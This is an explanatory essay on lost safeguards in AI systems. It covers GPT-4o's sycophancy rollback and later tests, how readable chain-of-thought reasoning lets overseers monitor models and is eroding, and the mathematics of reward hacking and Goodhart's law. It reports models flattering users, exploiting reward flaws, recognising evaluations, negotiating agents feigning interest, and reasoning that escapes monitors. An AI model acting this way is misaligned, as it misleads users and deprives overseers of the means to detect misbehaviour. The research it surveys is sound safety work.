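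In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, the company promised changes that were almost all about testing and communication, and it did not commit to stop rewarding thumbs-up ratings. In a Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technologists pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification. They also asked who had approved the launch and what score on which test would have stopped it.

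### What OpenAI measured next

OpenAI made the safeguard explicit in its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model that August, says that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the main chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

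These are large improvements, and the live figures are more convincing because they cover ordinary conversations. But OpenAI made all the measurements itself and doesn't say in the card whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test results. If so, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to flatter in ways the grader misses.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to reward responses that users approved of.

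### Tests by outsiders

Independent tests since then have been less encouraging. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the chatbot stated the user's false belief or stereotype as true.

| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
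|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

OpenAI's model did best, but it still gave way on most of the false beliefs. A few of these failures come from ignorance, because the count includes questions that a model got wrong at the start (2% for GPT-5.6 Terra). Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its result. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the final figures don't show how often models give way in everyday use. But they suggest that an offline test with a few fixed messages, like the one in the GPT-5 card, can miss many of these failures.

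Sycophancy may also have increased across the industry. Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026. The researchers repeated the original prompts for 50 published quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half the quirks had almost disappeared from the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy. This could be consistent with OpenAI's figures, which compare one company's models on its own traffic.

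The rate of sycophancy also depends a lot on the subject. Anthropic classified conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. According to the results, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Most researchers test models through an API, the connection software developers use, because it is easier to automate. But *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that social sycophancy differs between the API and the chat interface, so a good API score may not apply to the product most people use.

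### Release decisions since the rollback

OpenAI has since added related tests to its release process. In October 2025 it created test sets for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for mental health, and the following month, with GPT-5.1, it made both subjects part of its pre-launch review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass even before the company made it widely available to its own staff, although OpenAI added these because of the model's hacking ability.

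OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for a ChatGPT update that August, covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no heading for sycophancy in its table of contents. Sycophancy differs from emotional reliance because a model can endorse a false belief without encouraging emotional reliance.

Offline tests of the same update again gave worse results than live experiments. OpenAI ran long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out harmful answers about self-harm. In these tests, 90.1% of the model's messages complied with policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the version it replaced. OpenAI launched the update anyway, noting that undesirable answers had not increased in its live experiments, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

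This decision had better evidence behind it than the one in April 2025. The live experiments measured harmful answers directly rather than signs of user satisfaction, and OpenAI published the bad result. Still, conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, so a limited live test could easily miss an increase. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

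## Readable reasoning in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was in the answers they read. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in thousands of words. This text, called the chain of thought, can contain signs of trouble that the answer does not, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Developers can look for these signs by reading the text themselves or having other software read it.

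A language model's reasoning is readable without being designed that way because the model first learns to predict human text, a stage called pretraining. When it begins to reason in writing, it therefore uses roughly the language of textbooks and forum posts. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with this approach to mid-2023.

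In the simplest version of this training, the model writes reasoning z and then an answer y, and the reward r(y) depends only on the answer. A clear chain of thought and a garbled one therefore get the same reward if they lead to the same answer. The reasoning was legible at first because the model had been trained on human text, and it would stay legible only as long as further training happened not to move it away from human language.

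### Negotiating agents that drifted from English

Researchers at Facebook had met this problem years earlier, in messages between agents. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built software agents that bargained in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The resulting agents wrote fluently but conceded too easily, so the researchers then used reinforcement learning, with an agent's points from the final deal as its reward.

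The natural way to train negotiating agents with reinforcement learning is to let two of them practise with each other while both learn. When Lewis and colleagues tried this, the agents' messages diverged from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, and two agents that learn together can settle on any code that gets them a good deal.

The researchers kept the training close to human examples in two ways. They let only one agent learn and froze its partner at the version that imitated people. They also followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on the human negotiations.

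Together these largely worked. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The agent that only imitated people had a perplexity of 5.47 on human messages, meaning it was about as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely words. After reinforcement learning, its perplexity was 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that even this small increase may reflect different bargaining decisions rather than worse English.

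Because the agents still wrote English, the researchers could see that some had also learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and it would have been much harder to spot in a private code.

The frozen partner was better at preserving human language than at representing how people behave. The agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 7.1 points against that partner, which averaged 4.2. Against people, the same agent averaged 4.3, slightly less than the 4.7 of the agent trained only to imitate, because more people walked away from it without a deal.

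These agents at least wrote messages that a partner had to understand. A chain of thought has no such reader during training, so there is even less pressure to keep it in ordinary English.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to testing reinforcement learning without any anchor. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

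R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward was for a correct answer, which software could check in mathematics, coding and logic. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. The markers made the reasoning easy to find, but neither reward scored the text between them.

For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training algorithm compared each response's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

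Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A positive Aᵢ makes the whole response more likely in future, including its reasoning. Suppose all 16 responses have the right format, four are correct and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. Each correct response has an Aᵢ of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If one correct response switches between two languages halfway through a proof, its Aᵢ is still about 1.7, and the algorithm reinforces the switching along with the proof.

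The objective included a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps.

Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. But its reasoning became hard to read, and it occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the pretrained model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

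Much of R1-Zero's reasoning remained readable. In one response that DeepSeek reprints, an intermediate version of the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait." and writes in plain English that it will check its steps. After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero still wrote mostly in the language it had started with, though training gave it no reward for doing so.

### Readability restored for users

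DeepSeek repaired the problem in R1, the model it built next. It first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 150 words in Chinese would score 0.85 when the target was English. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward. It reports that the change caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", but that it kept the score because people prefer reasoning they can read.

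The drop in accuracy matters even though it was small. If readable reasoning lowers accuracy at all, a team that judges changes only by accuracy will eventually find a reason to drop it. DeepSeek justified accepting the lower accuracy by citing users' preferences and did not mention safety. An engineer working on a product that hides the reasoning from users could conclude from that explanation that the language reward no longer had a purpose.

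The new reward is also a narrow proxy. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Counting words in the target language captures part of legibility and none of coverage, so a chain of thought in flawless English can score well while leaving out the step that decided the answer.

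In the last stage of R1's training, one model scored only the final summary for helpfulness, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible, but another model scored the whole response for safety, including the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning for safety protects users who read it, but also rewards it for looking harmless, which could make it a worse guide to what the model will do.

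### Why the reasoning is worth reading

About 40 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, set out the safety case for readable reasoning in July 2025. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it an opportunity that training could easily destroy. Monitorability, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, is the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

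Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards within the stack, so a result from the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down and then reads it. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

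As a hypothetical example, a model that can take 50 steps for each word it writes would have to pass its reasoning through the text about 100 times to finish a task with 5,000 dependent steps, but could finish a task with 40 steps without doing so.

The second reason is propensity, a model's tendency to write down its reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. The model picked up this habit in training, and later training can change it.

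Monitoring has already had practical uses. When models exploited a flaw in their reward, their reasoning often revealed it, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Developers have also found faulty tests by reading chains of thought, including tests where the model had memorised the answers or recognised that it was being evaluated.

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could lose this:

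- They could scale up reinforcement learning that rewards only results, so that human text accounts for less of what shapes the model. R1-Zero is a mild example.
- They could reward the reasoning itself for being short, following a style or avoiding offensive content.
- They could affect the reasoning indirectly. Largely the same parts of a model write the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may also change the reasoning.
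- They could adopt designs that reason in long lists of numbers inside the model and write little or nothing down.

Developers have ordinary reasons for each of these. Shorter reasoning costs less to run, for instance, and inoffensive reasoning spares a company embarrassment. A developer could choose any of these without wanting to hide the reasoning, and would see an improvement if its tests covered only answers.

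Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that rewarding good reasoning directly could make models much better behaved, and that this might justify a small loss of monitorability. They are undecided about whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Showing it would help more people spot problems, but it would also put companies under pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable.

### A record that was never complete

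A sceptic could argue that losing readable reasoning matters little. Several experiments before 2025 found that chains of thought omit things that influenced the answer. If the text never faithfully described the model's computation, its readability may have falsely reassured developers.

Korbak and colleagues accept that the record is partial but argue that it can still add a layer of protection, because a monitor only has to catch some misbehaviour that other checks would miss. A written plan to cheat is good evidence of cheating, even if much cheating leaves no written plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) supports this with tests in which reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

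This defence of monitoring seems right, but the sceptic is correct that finding nothing suspicious in a chain of thought is weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly on tasks it could do without writing. Korbak and colleagues agree, and add that some dangerous acts may need hardly any reasoning. The value of a chain of thought as evidence therefore depends on how much a model can do without one, which had changed considerably by late 2026.

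### The state of the reasoning in 2026

Early measurements were fairly reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and saw no clear sign that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had made them harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over what their reasoning contained, and had less after more post-training. This lack of control also makes it hard for them to keep things out of their reasoning.

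By November the outlook for monitoring was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

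The finding about reinforcement learning is the opposite of the one in March, and the difference in models may fully explain this. The March result came from comparing open-weight models, while the later increase appeared in models of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, according to *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026). Either way, a reassuring trend in one generation of models did not reliably predict what happened in the next.

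That paper also describes models that became harder to monitor after the researchers trained them to adopt a persona. The training looked harmless and didn't have the models practice concealment. Reviewers who checked only whether a change encouraged concealment would have approved it.

The effect of pretraining is harder to counter. Pretraining teams have always tried to lower perplexity, since a model that predicts text better is usually better at everything else. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity are reliably better at working without written reasoning. If so, progress on the field's most common measure goes with a loss of this protection, and every developer has a reason to keep lowering perplexity.

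A model's architecture can also reduce how much of its reasoning has to appear in text. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. In the invented example above, ten passes would raise the steps per word from 50 to 500, so the 5,000-step task would have to pass through the text about ten times instead of 100.

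AISI, which tests leading models before their release, has found the same trend. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. They thought its foundations would erode unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties behind monitorability were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

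AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working, rating difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. Before GPT-6 Astra, the hardest problems any tested model could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. Astra solved problems that would take about 40, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Recent models were also better at controlling what their reasoning included when researchers told them to, though they could not do this reliably over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

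The reasoning may also be getting harder to read. Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that words such as "craft", "vantage" and "marinade" become far more frequent as training goes on. He estimates that they carry roughly their English meaning a third of the time and that their meaning is otherwise too vague to determine. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports his explanation, which is that nothing in training pushes the reasoning towards standard English. This is one reader's impression from a podcast interview, but he has read more of this text than almost anyone, and R1-Zero's reward would lead us to expect what he describes.

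The written reasoning may still be useful, since a model that could solve a problem silently may still write down its working. But the protection then depends more on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning and less on its need to do so. Like X's fixed discount on strangers' posts, this protection can weaken gradually without anyone deciding to remove it.

### On record before it was gone

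Readable reasoning at first met all three tests for an unstated constraint. It limited how much a model could work out unseen, it helped people catch misbehaviour, and nobody had written it into an objective or rule as a protection. The protection had been stated by 2025 at the latest, when Korbak and colleagues described it and listed what might destroy it, while most models still reasoned in fairly plain language. Facebook, by contrast, stated the value of letting users choose their own sources only when recommendations were already replacing that choice.

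The early warning had practical results. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the scores and consider them before training or releasing a model, going back to an earlier version if necessary. OpenAI and AISI now take such measurements, so there are figures for the decline, but no platform has published a comparable test of the social-graph filter. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

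The warning did not stop the decline. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, and his company produced Astra a year later. Constantin reports that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability, which suggests that he sees competition as part of the problem. A loss with no single cause is also hard to reverse. Meta could give teenagers a feed of the accounts they follow by changing one rule, but a developer cannot keep the other benefits of better pretraining while removing the part that lets a model reason without writing out its steps.

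It may be possible to train some of the protection back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarise an experiment that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

I(Z; O) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is a reader's uncertainty about the output O before seeing the reasoning Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. If the model is equally likely to approve or refuse a request, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that shows which the model will do removes that bit, while reasoning that would look the same either way leaves the reader's uncertainty unchanged.

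The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, in one case because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. The method is more direct than DeepSeek's count of English words because it rewards reasoning that gives the reader information about the outcome.

The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* scores the model's reasoning, which is one of the practices Korbak and colleagues warned about. The researchers argue that the reward comes from the model's own output and uses no monitor, so training gives the model no particular monitor to get around. They also wanted a guarantee that training would not teach a model to write convincing reasoning while keeping the ability to conceal, but the paper concedes that no training objective can provide one.

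## Why a wider choice can break an imperfect objective

Feeds, chatbots and reasoning models lost their protections in different ways, but the losses have a common structure. A system chooses from a set F of allowed options and takes the one with the highest proxy score U:

x* = the option x in F with the largest U(x)

People care about the option's true value V(x) and want its harm H(x) to stay below some limit h. The proxy leaves out harm. The limit can still hold every time, even though nobody has written it down, if F happens to contain no option with H(x) above h.

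If engineers replace F with a larger set that contains everything in F, the best available score can't fall, because the old top-scoring option is still available. But the value and harm of the chosen option can each rise or fall. A team that judges the change by U alone will see a gain or no change, however harmful the new choice is. If U matched V exactly, the larger set could never make things worse, so the damage requires both a wider choice and an imperfect objective.

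*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small numerical example. An AI model can give one of three answers, and the proxy score puts 60% weight on acceptability and 40% on a spurious quality that raters reward by mistake.

| Answer | Frequency before optimisation | Acceptability | Spurious quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
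| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If only A and B are available, the proxy selects A, the best answer. Adding C changes the selection to C, the worst answer, which raises the score by 0.02 and lowers acceptability by 0.5.

An option that a system cannot find is in practice outside F. Better search can therefore enlarge F even if no rule changes.

### What a limit costs

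In economics, a limit's shadow price is the gain in U from loosening the limit slightly. Formally, it is the slope of U*(c), the best score available when the limit is set at c, as the limit loosens. The shadow price is zero if the limit excludes nothing the system would have picked.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a simplified feed with four attributes that people value: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is their sum. Because attention is scarce, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, which we can take to be the sum of those two.

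If an unstated limit keeps diversity and well-being each at c or more, the optimiser gives them exactly c and splits the remaining attention equally between revenue and engagement quality, which are each √(50 − c²). The proxy is 2√(50 − c²), and the limit's shadow price is 2c ÷ √(50 − c²).

| Limit c | Proxy | True value | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 3.2 |
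| 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0 |

Loosening the limit from 7 to 5 helps, because the old feed had too little of what the proxy measures. Loosening it below 5 does more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising, and the shadow price stays positive until the limit is gone. A team that watches only the proxy therefore keeps seeing encouraging results after loosening has started to do harm.

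Organizations tend to remove the limits whose removal would most improve the measured objective. A large potential gain, or high shadow price, may mean that a limit blocks good options or that it blocks harmful ones that score well, and the size of the gain doesn't show which. The gain also changes over time. Removing Facebook's filter would have gained the company almost nothing while EdgeRank gave strangers' posts a score near zero. The potential gain grew as rankers learned to predict interest without affinity and as friends posted less.

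Measured gains also tend to overstate the benefit of the changes that teams accept. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change whose true effect is a loss of e, tested with normally distributed noise of standard deviation e. About 16% of such tests show a gain. In those tests the noise averages 1.53e, so the change appears, on average, to gain about half of e.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about proxies that omit some of the attributes people value. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute further. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, true value eventually drops below any given level.

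The second result depends on strong assumptions. People must want more of every attribute, resources must be scarce enough that gaining more of one eventually means losing some of another, and those trades must eventually stop being worthwhile. The proxy must also stay fixed while the system maximises it. Companies revise their objectives, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep true value rising if the optimiser moves slowly relative to the people correcting it.

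They also show that a proxy becomes safe if the omitted attributes can't change. With diversity and well-being fixed, any gain in revenue or engagement quality is a gain in true value. An accidental limit can have the same effect without anyone knowing, if it keeps the omitted attributes fixed, but nobody has shown that the social-graph filter did so.

### The same proxy with more policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could ever mislead. Write J₁(π) for the expected total proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

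J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition refers to a set of policies, so the same two rewards can be unhackable on one set and hackable on a larger one.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. The proxy counts only the attic. If the robot's battery lasts for one room, cleaning the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's true measure, while cleaning either of the other rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure, so improving the proxy score never makes the owner worse off. If the battery lasts for two rooms, it can. Cleaning only the attic still scores 1 on both measures, but cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true measure, so the robot gets a higher proxy score by choosing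 the option the owner values less.

Their first theorem covers any set that includes all the small variations on some policy, such as slightly different probabilities for each action. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so it has the same slope everywhere in the space of those frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward sloped in different directions, some small change to the policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

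A second, more hopeful theorem is that every finite set of policies has some imperfect but useful proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward that isn't constant either rises or falls the whole way, so it must either agree completely with the true reward or contradict it.

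Restricting the options can therefore make a safe proxy possible, but the theorem doesn't show that a company's engagement score is such a proxy. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. The robot with the larger battery may well clean the attic and one other room, because the proxy gives it no reason not to. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They conclude that, in practice, developers who optimise a reward must limit either the policies available or the amount of optimisation.

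### Removing one fault while another remains

Economists reached a related conclusion much earlier. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for an optimum can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions is generally no longer the best policy. Removing one of two distortions may then reduce welfare. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, adding another distortion could even improve it.

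A polluting monopoly is a standard example. Suppose buyers will pay 10 − Q for the last of Q units, each unit costs 2 to make, and each causes 5 of pollution damage that the producer doesn't pay for. Total welfare, including the pollution damage, is 3Q − Q²/2.

| | Output Q | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 4 | 4.0 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 8 | −8.0 |
| Monopoly, pollution tax of 5 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
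| Competition, pollution tax of 5 | 3 | 4.5 |

A polluting monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, which happens to restrict pollution too. Breaking up the monopoly does serious damage unless somebody taxes pollution, in which case it does good.

The result carries over to feeds because its mathematics does not depend on markets, a point that *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* develops for other fields. The social-graph filter restricted choice as the monopoly restricted output, and the engagement score corresponds to the untaxed pollution. Opening the feed should help if the objective is good but may not if it is bad, so a company that intends to open the feed and fix the objective has reason to fix the objective first. In Saeed and colleagues' simulation, removing the filter likewise did little damage unless the feed was also ranked by popularity.

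The theorem is a reason not to assume that removing a restriction always helps, but it doesn't identify which removals hurt. It also doesn't justify assuming that an old restriction must have been doing good.

### The best of 1,500 or of 100 million

The damage from a larger pool depends on the errors in the score. Suppose each post's score is U = V + E, where V is the post's true value to the reader and E is an exploitable error, such as the boost from a misleading headline, that raises the score without benefiting the reader. Let V and E be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The ranker shows the post with the highest U.

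The expected maximum of n standard normal draws, mₙ, is about 3.4 when n is 1,500 (roughly the number of posts Facebook once had available for each visit) and about 5.7 when n is 100 million.

- The variances of V and E add up, so U has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The expected winning score is √2 · mₙ.
- V and E have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to have produced a high total. Each contributes half the winning score on average, which is mₙ/√2.

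With 1,500 posts, the winner scores 4.8, with 2.4 from true value and 2.4 from exploitation. With 100 million, it scores 8.1, with 4.0 from each. The larger pool therefore gives the reader a better but more exploitative post.

The winning post can still exceed an unstated limit as the pool grows. If harm begins when E exceeds 3.5, the same ranker picks a harmful post about 7% of the time from the small pool and about 77% of the time from the large one. If each unit of exploitation reduces the value to the reader by k units, the net benefit is (1 − k) · mₙ/√2, so a larger pool makes readers worse off whenever k is greater than 1.

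Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the normal case benign. Among posts scoring above a high cut-off m, the correlation between score and true value shrinks, here to roughly √2/m, but true value keeps rising with m. This holds even if V and E are correlated, provided the score still correlates positively with V.

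### When the errors have heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so a few draws are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimising a measure helps depends largely on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

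V is still standard normal, and E now has a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed. Its standard deviation is about 1.7, so the table also includes a normal E with the same spread. The scores in the heavy-tailed rows are medians, because a few huge values distort the mean.

| Exploitable component | Posts | Winning score | True value of the winner |
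|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1,500 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 100 million | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.7 | 1,500 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.7 | 100 million | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,500 | about 13 | about 0.3 |
| Heavy-tailed | 100 million | about 540 | less than 0.01 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the larger pool multiplies the winning post's score by 40 but removes nearly all of its true value. The average post has a value of 0, so the winner is barely better than a post picked at random.

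When E is heavy-tailed, a little true value makes almost no difference to which post wins at extreme scores. To reach a score of 540, a post with V = 3 needs an E of at least 537 instead of 540, which is only about 1.7% more likely. When E is normal, V = 3 is a huge advantage in reaching a score of 5, because E is about 80,000 times more likely to exceed 2 than to exceed 5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If V and E are independent, and E has a sufficiently regular heavy tail that is much heavier than V's, the expected true value of options scoring above a cut-off returns to the overall average as the cut-off rises. Selecting the top scorer from a modest pool is better than picking at random, so the winner's expected true value must peak at some pool size and then fall.

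The lottery in Saeed and colleagues' simulation, where early luck gave a few posts an enormous lead in reshares, looks much like this.

True value can also fall without heavy-tailed errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that if errors are normally distributed but vary most among low-value options, the top-scoring option can be worth less than a random pick. This wider spread means the highest scores come from the worst options. Such a pattern seems plausible for feeds, where a worthless post can be either dull or irresistible. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors go with low value, and true value falls to its minimum.

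Real scores seem to fail less often than the theory suggests, at least in small pools. Gui and colleagues took sets of 32 AI-written answers to each of many questions and checked whether picking the highest-scoring one stopped helping as the number of candidates grew. Failures were rare, and all were in code generation.

However, choosing the best of 32 answers reveals little about choosing the best of millions. Gui and colleagues prove that selection from n options depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of the scores. If a flaw affects only the highest-scoring one in 10 million posts, it can change the winner's expected true value by at most 0.015% of the possible range in a pool of 1,500. But in a pool of 100 million, the winner is almost certainly one of the affected posts. Years of good results with a small pool are therefore no evidence that the same ranker is safe with a large one.

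### Penalties for moving away from a starting model

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings have a partial substitute for a limit on options. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version:

maximise (expected proxy reward) − β · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model starts giving answers that the old model almost never gave, the penalty grows, and those answers must bring enough extra reward to offset it.

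Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the proxy reward has a heavy tail. In the t-distribution above, about one answer in a billion has an E over 1,000. If the model learns to give such answers 1% of the time, the average reward rises by at least 10, at a KL of about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with an E over a million one time in 100,000, the average reward also rises by at least 10, but the KL is only about 0.0003. Rarer and more extreme exploits can therefore raise the reward as much with a smaller KL penalty. The ordinary answers hardly change, so the average true value hardly changes either.

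If errors have light tails and are independent of true value, true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails, but they could not search every possible answer. Other researchers had already seen true quality fall as training raised the rewards from similar models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and value are not independent in practice.

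*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. A designer might sensibly choose average speed as a proxy for good traffic, for example, because the two go together when people drive normally. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised average speed on the motorway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

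They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r as the correlation between proxy and true reward,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

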